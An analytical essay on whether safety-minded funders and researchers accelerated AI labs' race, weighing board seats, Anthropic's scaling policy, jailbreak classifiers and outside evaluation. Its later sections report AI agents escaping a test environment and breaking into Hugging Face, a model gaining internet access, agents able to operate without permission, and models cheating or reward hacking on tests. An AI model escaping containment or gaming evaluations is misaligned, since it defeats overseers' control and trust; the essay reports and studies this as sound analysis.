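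Suppose that GPT-3 came 11 months early, that safety-minded researchers were responsible for half of that, and that later catching up would have removed half of their share. As a rough estimate, their work on GPT-3 would then have brought AGI forward by a little under three months. Adding Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT would roughly double this, although the two overlap because ChatGPT was built on the same line of models. Both halves are guesses. If the researchers were responsible for all 11 months and nobody would have caught up, GPT-3 alone would have brought AGI forward by almost a year.

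Safety-motivated researchers therefore most plausibly sped up AGI by a few months, and possibly by a year. Three years is hard to reconcile with Google's models. Google had invented the transformer and, in 2019, had already trained a model with a third of the computing power used for GPT-3. A three-year speedup would mean that, without these researchers, Google would not have scaled up language models further until about 2023, nor would anyone else.

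## Did helping to start more labs make the race worse?

Helping to start more labs probably made the race worse, mostly before 2023, when very few companies could train the best models. Now that there are many strong developers, adding or removing one has much less effect.

Rivalry between labs can add to the risk even if it doesn't speed up AI. Suppose a dangerous level of capability arrives in 2030 whatever happens. A lab that gets there two years ahead of everyone else can spend a year on testing and still be first. If three labs get there within a month of each other, each has a few weeks at most for testing, and the one that tests least has the best chance of winning.

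### From DeepMind to OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic partly as a reaction to OpenAI. The best evidence for the first link is the founders' emails, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, about sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware, which reported the exchange, wrote that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded.

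OpenAI and DeepMind were competing from OpenAI's first day. Musk had rejected a plan to announce $100 million in funding because the figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and suggested $1 billion. On launch day, Altman told him that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers "to try to kill it" (also recounted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He told OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and wanted a significant result within six to nine months to impress them.

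Musk feared that Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared this fear, but that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator too. That same day, Musk stopped funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

The emails are better evidence of motive than later interviews, because the founders were writing privately and did not know how things would turn out. But they do not prove that OpenAI would never have existed without DeepMind. Musk and Altman were both ambitious and thought AI was the most important thing they could work on, and they might have found fault with whichever company was ahead.

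### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a promise meant to prevent a race to AGI. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. This became known as the merge-and-assist clause.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation into what happened to the clause when Microsoft invested in 2019. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the top one, which was to keep the clause. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

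According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker's evidence includes memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, and Sutskever had also fallen out with Altman.

Amodei's group had other reasons to leave. According to Keach Hagey's reporting, summarised by The Decoder, Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. He was also appalled by a suggestion that OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima attributes the departure to struggles over power and credit as well as worries about safety. The New York Times, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that the group first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out and left when that failed.

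Safety was therefore one of several causes of the split. Without safety concerns, some of the group might still have left, but they would have had less reason to leave together and less appeal to the worried investors who funded Anthropic's first year. They could also have joined DeepMind, strengthening an existing competitor without adding a new one. By June 2026, according to Business Today (2026), Amodei was talking about the split in terms of competition, saying "We'll see who wins in the market".

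### A model of the race

The safety community's own researchers had warned that extra competitors could be dangerous. In October 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of how careful each team would be in a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

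> score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

The number *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, while skill can be worth ten. If *µ* is 0.5, a weak but reckless team can beat the most skilled team if that team is careful.

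The other important number is enmity, *e*, which is how much each team would mind if another team won. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to that team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety while the others kept theirs. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

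> s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the answer is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. With two teams, *s* = 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With three teams, *s* falls to 2 ÷ 3, and the chance of disaster is one in three. The technology and the teams' attitudes are the same, but each team now has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

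Better information makes the race more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same values of *e* and *µ*:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
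| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

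Today's labs are closest to the last column of the table, because they release products and publish test scores that show roughly how good their models are. In that column, a third team raises the risk by about 11 percentage points, compared with 33 when no team knows any team's capabilities. Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. If *e* drops to 0.5, three teams that know each other's capabilities have a 32% chance of disaster, lower than the 42% for two teams with an *e* of 1. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who distrusted the leaders of an existing lab, so each probably added enmity as well as another team.

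Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to have fewer teams was to encourage mergers, which is what OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause would have done.

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, all teams care equally about avoiding disaster, so it leaves out both a newcomer more careful than the others and a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. Both possibilities are central to the case for Anthropic.

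### Karnofsky's case for staying in the race

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that many developers don't want to slow down. Many people who worry about AI see the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to go more slowly but none dares to do so alone. Karnofsky thinks this explains almost nothing about AI, though he accepts that if it were true, a company that raced would be part of the problem, much like someone who drops litter.

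In his view, some developers don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. He thinks that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier.

Karnofsky then imagines that everyone who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He expects that AI development would slow only slightly, mainly from the loss of talented people, and that the remaining developers would take most of the money and many of the staff. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks this way of slowing it would do more harm than good.

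Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei. He was also talking about the industry in 2025, when it had many more strong competitors than in 2015 or 2021. In a 2023 forum discussion, he wrote that he had been considerably more negative in mid-2022 about trying to build a successful, careful AI lab, because he worried that it would speed up the field. After ChatGPT came out, he thought one more lab would do less extra harm. Anthropic had raised its first two rounds of funding by the spring of 2022, when by his account there was more reason to worry.

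### How one more lab can draw in others

Karnofsky's critic in that discussion distrusted the argument that others would have raced anyway. In the critic's view, a strong new competitor shows investors that catching up is possible, which encourages them to fund more labs, and it also puts pressure on the leader. The critic thought that in mid-2023 only Anthropic had products close to OpenAI's, and gave the example of a new version of Claude that could read about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The critic thought OpenAI would now have to respond with something impressive.

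The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by prompting OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring powerful AI forward by the same amount, since research would have continued in the meantime. A later release would also have delayed politicians' interest in AI. He is probably right that three to five months is too high an estimate, but OpenAI can rush a release and skip some testing without changing when powerful AI arrives.

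There is also some evidence that labs lead to more labs. Musk helped found OpenAI and later started xAI. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, is now chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic can push its rivals to behave more responsibly, and can do so best when it is ahead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

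The critic also thought a careful lab would weaken the case for regulation, because a lab that needs to attract investors and staff can't say too loudly that AI companies should slow down until they can prove their systems are safe. The critic expected such a lab to end up opposing rules that would slow it down. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, because a rule that applies to every company wouldn't necessarily put any of them at a disadvantage.

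The critic's prediction fits the first few years better than 2026. Amodei still thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But in November 2026 he proposed a law that would require independent testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI's record is less encouraging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

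### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Karnofsky had said that the race was not this kind of coordination problem. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research if necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan.

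The calls intensified in September. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

Then, on September 12, the leaders of four of the biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, but said that limits on the pace of AI would need agreement across the industry and eventually between countries. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis also agreed.

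If they all meant it, Karnofsky was wrong about the leading American labs. But agreeing in public is easy. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei made his proposal when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their calls were just an attempt to get rules that suited them.

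OpenAI has twice paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. In August it paused parts of its frontier model development after its AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. So a lab can pause on its own for a week or two after an accident, but pausing for a year would be much harder because its rivals could overtake it.

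The labs' history may make an agreement easier. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who took catastrophic risk seriously from the start, and people who had never worried about it might have been slower to support Amodei's proposal. This is a benefit of having helped those founders, but a single leading lab could slow down without persuading three others.

China is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. Berkowitz found no similar movement to slow down there, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Chinese companies are close behind. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks. A Mozilla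 report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Amodei believes an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. If that lead is four months, they can't get the extra year without an agreement that includes China. Having one fewer American lab today would do little to change that.

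Not helping to start new labs a decade ago might have made more difference than Anthropic leaving the race would now. Chinese developers have been able to learn from American models and published research, so if the American race had been slower or less crowded, Chinese AI might also be less advanced today. The strength of Chinese AI in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the race would continue if Anthropic left it now, but much weaker evidence that the race would have been just as fierce if nobody had helped to start OpenAI or Anthropic.

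## Did board seats and shares change how the labs behaved?

Board seats and shares gave the safety community little lasting control over the labs. Supporters had hoped that a worried director or shareholder could hold a lab back when its rivals rushed, offsetting some of the harm from a fiercer race. But most of the safeguards they and the founders obtained failed once keeping them required serious sacrifices. Those that held up best were controlled by founders or backed by a public official.

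### DeepMind's conditions

DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale, and they also wanted Google to keep their technology out of military use. It is unclear how much credit the safety community deserves for this. Tallinn had sat on DeepMind's board, but he was a minor shareholder, and the founders had worries of their own about AI.

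DeepMind's ethics board met once, informally, in 2015, and then effectively ceased to exist. DeepMind's leaders also tried to negotiate more independence from Google and failed. Hassabis later said he had decided to stop putting energy into "trustless negotiation" and put it into building real trust instead. After that, DeepMind could keep its safeguards only as long as Google agreed with them.

In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons and surveillance. It dropped those exclusions in 2025, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. The next year Google negotiated a contract that would let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to stop it. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also proposed a body to review military uses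 and took the idea to Hassabis, who told him to send it to two policy staff. Google signed the contract without adopting his proposal, and Turner resigned. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed.

A military contract is only loosely connected to the risk of an AI takeover, but it is a good test of the 2014 conditions because the founders had tried to rule out military use. Google kept its ban on weapons work for seven years, but it adopted the ban after its employees protested against a military project, so the terms of the sale may have had little to do with it.

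### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

When Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, it said it would judge the partnership by whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. After three years it would consider renewing the grant, depending on whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing the risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Open Philanthropy has not published a review that answers these questions.

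Judging by Moskovitz's recollections, Karnofsky used his OpenAI board seat mainly for persuasion, and it is hard to name a decision it changed. Karnofsky was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit company and took Microsoft's first $1 billion, but Amodei, an employee, caught the provision in the Microsoft deal that undermined the merge-and-assist clause.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the new company and could dismiss its chief executive. Few investors would have chosen to leave that power with a charity. This may count in the seat's favour, since Karnofsky may have argued for it, but other directors and OpenAI's founders also had reasons to want it.

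Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, also had ties to effective altruism. Their seats did not guarantee them basic information. Toner later said the board was not told about ChatGPT in advance and learned of its release from Twitter.

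### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023 and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, Greg Brockman, Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. That autumn Altman tried to remove Toner from the board over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

On November 17 the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed four of the six votes, so either Toner or McCauley could have prevented the dismissal by voting no.

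Altman was back within five days. The directors gave almost no details of what he had done, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their board seats in the settlement.

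The seat was worth something, because the safety community's directors helped to remove the head of the best-known AI company in the world, which no shareholder or outside critic could have done. But they made serious mistakes. They did not win over Microsoft or enough of the senior staff beforehand, and they could not or would not explain their decision afterwards. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees who feared a catastrophe therefore had no clear reason to side with the board.

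Better preparation might have won the directors a compromise, such as a stronger board with Altman still in charge, but it probably would not have kept him out. The employees would still have had their shares and Microsoft's offer to hire them, and OpenAI could not have trained its next model without its employees and Microsoft's computers. In 2017, when OpenAI lived on donations, a director who represented a large donor could have threatened to withhold money it needed, but by 2023 the donor's money was long spent.

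The safety community's seat on OpenAI's board was valuable but badly used, and the best time to use it was years before Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Karnofsky and his successors might have secured more independent directors, or a rule that the board must approve major releases, while OpenAI still had reason to please them. The community lost its remaining influence on the board by using the seat to dismiss Altman.

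The nonprofit's legal status constrained OpenAI more than the nonprofit's directors had. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under the agreement OpenAI reached with them in October 2025, the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors, and a safety committee could halt the release of a model.

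That agreement may not last either. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of OpenAI's structure who expects trouble if it gets in the way of selling shares to the public at a good price. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic tried to solve the problem in advance by selling non-voting shares to big investors such as FTX, Amazon and Google. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

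Investors can still have influence without votes. Several of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts set conditions for its financing and consequences for unpaid rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Amodei wrote in an internal memo that investors who might put in more money later could gain "some soft power".

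Critics think Amazon has already had such influence. They say Anthropic lobbied hard against a rule in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that would have made providers of computing power check who their customers were. The rule would have made little difference to Anthropic but mattered to Amazon. This is only weak evidence of pressure, since Anthropic may have chosen to help an important partner without being asked.

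Withholding votes from investors also reduced the influence of those who worried about catastrophe. A single special share gives Anthropic's founders their majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning in the company's filing that ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the result of any vote. Any shares that Tallinn and other early backers have kept now give them almost no say, while each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their part in the controlling vote.

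Anthropic's main check on its founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set it up at the end of its third funding round, in 2023, and gave it a special class of share that lets it elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, though its choice for one of those seats needs additional approval. The founders control the general vote, which fills the other three seats.

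Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. But by October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Amodei, who could break ties. The shareholders' directors could therefore outvote the trust's until the trust filled the seat.

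The trustees have also become less closely connected to the safety community. Paul Christiano was one of the first five. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office that October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None had made a career in AI safety. A fifth trustee, Tino Cuéllar, had helped oversee Anthropic since January, then left to take a job there.

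Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also found that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Fortune reported that, before the company went public, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how large that majority had to be.

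There are good reasons for some of this. A board that nobody could overrule might make a terrible mistake, as many of OpenAI's employees thought theirs had in 2023. The founders' special share protects them from shareholders who want faster growth. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* also gave protection from outside shareholders as the reason for the share. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share, it disappears, and the trust would then have much more power. But the share means that Anthropic's caution depends mostly on seven people, and that the trust has the clearest authority over them where they are least likely to resist.

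Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom but doesn't determine how they use it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept such a high price even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation can consider the public interest. They also have wide leeway to decide what the public interest is. Anthropic's directors could cite it to justify either slowing down or staying ahead of a less careful rival.

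### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

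Anthropic weakened the policy in steps. In an early version, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a later version left this out without any announcement. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before training models that reached the level below, and acknowledged this only in the notes to the next version. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to trigger, so that the standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

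The third version, released on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Firstpost reported that Anthropic gave Business Insider a more direct reason, blaming "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, rules for outside reviewers and an appendix on what Anthropic will do in relation to competitors.

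Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them now expect a lab to keep a safety commitment only while it doesn't interfere much with business. Competition does make it harder to pause alone, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when there is pressure to continue.

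While it lasted, the policy led Anthropic to adopt stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, though in a narrower form. GovAI also notes that company policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Because Anthropic can't repeal those laws the way it can rewrite its own policy, this may prove to be a larger benefit than anything the policy did inside the company, although critics accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken earlier safety bills.

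### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for its principles comes from its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

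Google faced much the same choice and gave the Pentagon what it wanted. The difference fits the companies' structures, since Amodei and his co-founders could refuse without asking a parent company, while Hassabis worked for one. The people involved may also have mattered, as Hassabis had already helped write the post that dropped Google's restrictions.

The dispute shows that critics go too far if they say Anthropic always puts business first. It is much weaker evidence about the trust, because there is no sign that the trustees had to make Amodei do anything. It also doesn't show that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model. Anthropic lost some revenue and got into a fight with the government by refusing one customer, but it could lose its place among the leading labs if it paused for long. It had also withdrawn its promise to pause in February.

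### Which powers lasted

How long a safeguard lasted depended largely on who was able to remove it.

| Safeguard | Who could remove or defeat it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google | Met once |
| Google's ban on AI for weapons | Google | Lasted from 2018 to 2025 |
| OpenAI directors' power to dismiss Altman | Employees and Microsoft, by siding with him | Worked for five days |
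| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agreed | Survived in a changed form |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Lasted from 2023 to February 2026 |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic's leaders | Survived the Pentagon's pressure |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees acting together | Can elect four of seven directors; has not faced an open conflict |

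OpenAI's nonprofit survived because OpenAI needed permission from officials who had no stake in its success. Anthropic kept its limits on military use because its leaders wanted to and had enough control to do so. The safety community can claim little credit for the nonprofit's survival, since OpenAI was a charity before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. It can claim more credit for Anthropic's limits, because its members chose to back founders who might refuse a powerful customer. That choice probably influenced Anthropic more than any rights that came with the shares.

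Early investors could have asked Anthropic for firmer commitments. Moskovitz came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and according to one critic, so did Nishad Singh of FTX. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a general aim at the time but never an explicit commitment. The best time to get the policy written into a contract that someone outside the company could enforce was when Moskovitz and FTX invested, because Anthropic was struggling to find money elsewhere.

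## Did the labs' safety work lower the risk, and would others have done it?

The case that the safety community's support lowered the risk depends mostly on the labs' safety work, since board seats and shares achieved so little. That work probably lowered the risk, but other people would have done much of it within a few years. The hardest part to replace is research that customers had no reason to pay for, such as looking for hidden aims in a model that seems to behave well.

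In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours in which he defended staying in the race, Karnofsky argued that a competitive lab can reduce risk by making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same, and it can publish evidence about how powerful models behave. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could do all this and still compete. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing so, though he warned that this might not last.

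Safety work uses staff and computing power that a rival can put into better models. Karnofsky argues that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted the company to accept this disadvantage, so recruiting them partly makes up for it. If he is right, the same work would have put a lab without such recruits at a greater disadvantage.

### Cheap methods that rivals copy

Karnofsky compares safety research to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse). To train the filters, Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed and forbidden and has a model produce many examples of both. One filter checks the user's question and another checks the answer as the model writes it. In tests Anthropic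 published in early 2025, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took about 24% more computing power.

Karnofsky said only that the aim was to make the classifiers easy for other companies to adopt. OpenAI introduced a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology questions in July 2025, two months after Anthropic first used its classifiers to protect a new model. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it had been filtering harmful content for years, and its models were becoming dangerous in the same way as Anthropic's at about the same time.

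Anthropic's rivals now have effective safeguards. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single jailbreak attempts for chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. The results don't show whether either company borrowed anything from Anthropic.

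RLHF is a much clearer case of copying, but it spread largely because it made chatbots easier to sell. This is a general problem for the argument, because safety methods spread most easily when they also improve the product, and someone would probably have developed those methods for profit anyway. Methods that only make catastrophe less likely need public or legal pressure to spread.

Karnofsky has seen such a push work on food companies. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked them to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He thinks the companies have kept about half of these promises, perhaps more. The campaigners didn't need to own farms, but someone had to work out a standard that was cheap and still helped the animals. For AI, working out such a standard often means testing ideas on a real product.

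### Competition to look responsible

Scaling policies like Anthropic's are the best example of a practice that spread from one lab to others. OpenAI published its own three months after Anthropic, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to do the same. Karnofsky pointed out that even xAI has such a policy.

Anthropic didn't invent the idea alone, however. Karnofsky worked it out in 2023 with Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because they saw that AI companies wanted to look responsible. Without Anthropic, they would have needed another company to go first. OpenAI might have been willing, since it followed soon afterwards, though it may have done so only because Anthropic went first. Backing Anthropic therefore probably brought these policies forward by months, or at most a year or two. The safety community deserves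 more credit for the idea, which came from its members and which GovAI considers a foundation for later laws.

The policies also changed Anthropic's staffing and priorities. According to Karnofsky, the security team said it couldn't meet the new policy without more staff, and got them. He says Anthropic gave the classifiers priority and resources because it had promised stronger protection against jailbreaks. In his experience, the policies work best when a commitment is difficult but achievable, and much less well when the only way to keep it is to stop.

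Karnofsky says the policies were never meant to make one company pause while its rivals carried on. He says METR's original version allowed a company to continue if competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about what was happening. He also thinks some companies made promises sincerely but would not have kept them. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky argued for the 2026 revision that removed Anthropic's promise to pause. So rivals copied the written policies, but competition didn't produce a pause that any of them could rely on.

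Outside evaluation has also spread. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without permission on a small scale.

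In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

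OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, or both may have been responding to that summer's accidents. Meta took part in the pilot even though the safety community had done little to build its AI division. Either Meta felt pressure from more careful rivals, or a company doesn't need founders who fear catastrophe to give evaluators access.

### Evidence that only a developer can gather

Outsiders can learn a lot about how models misbehave without building their own. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a security firm's test of 22 frontier models on hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up the published answer. Without the cheating, the success rate was 26.1%.

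In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models to test whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the result accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments varied what the agents saw but did not vary how developers had trained them.

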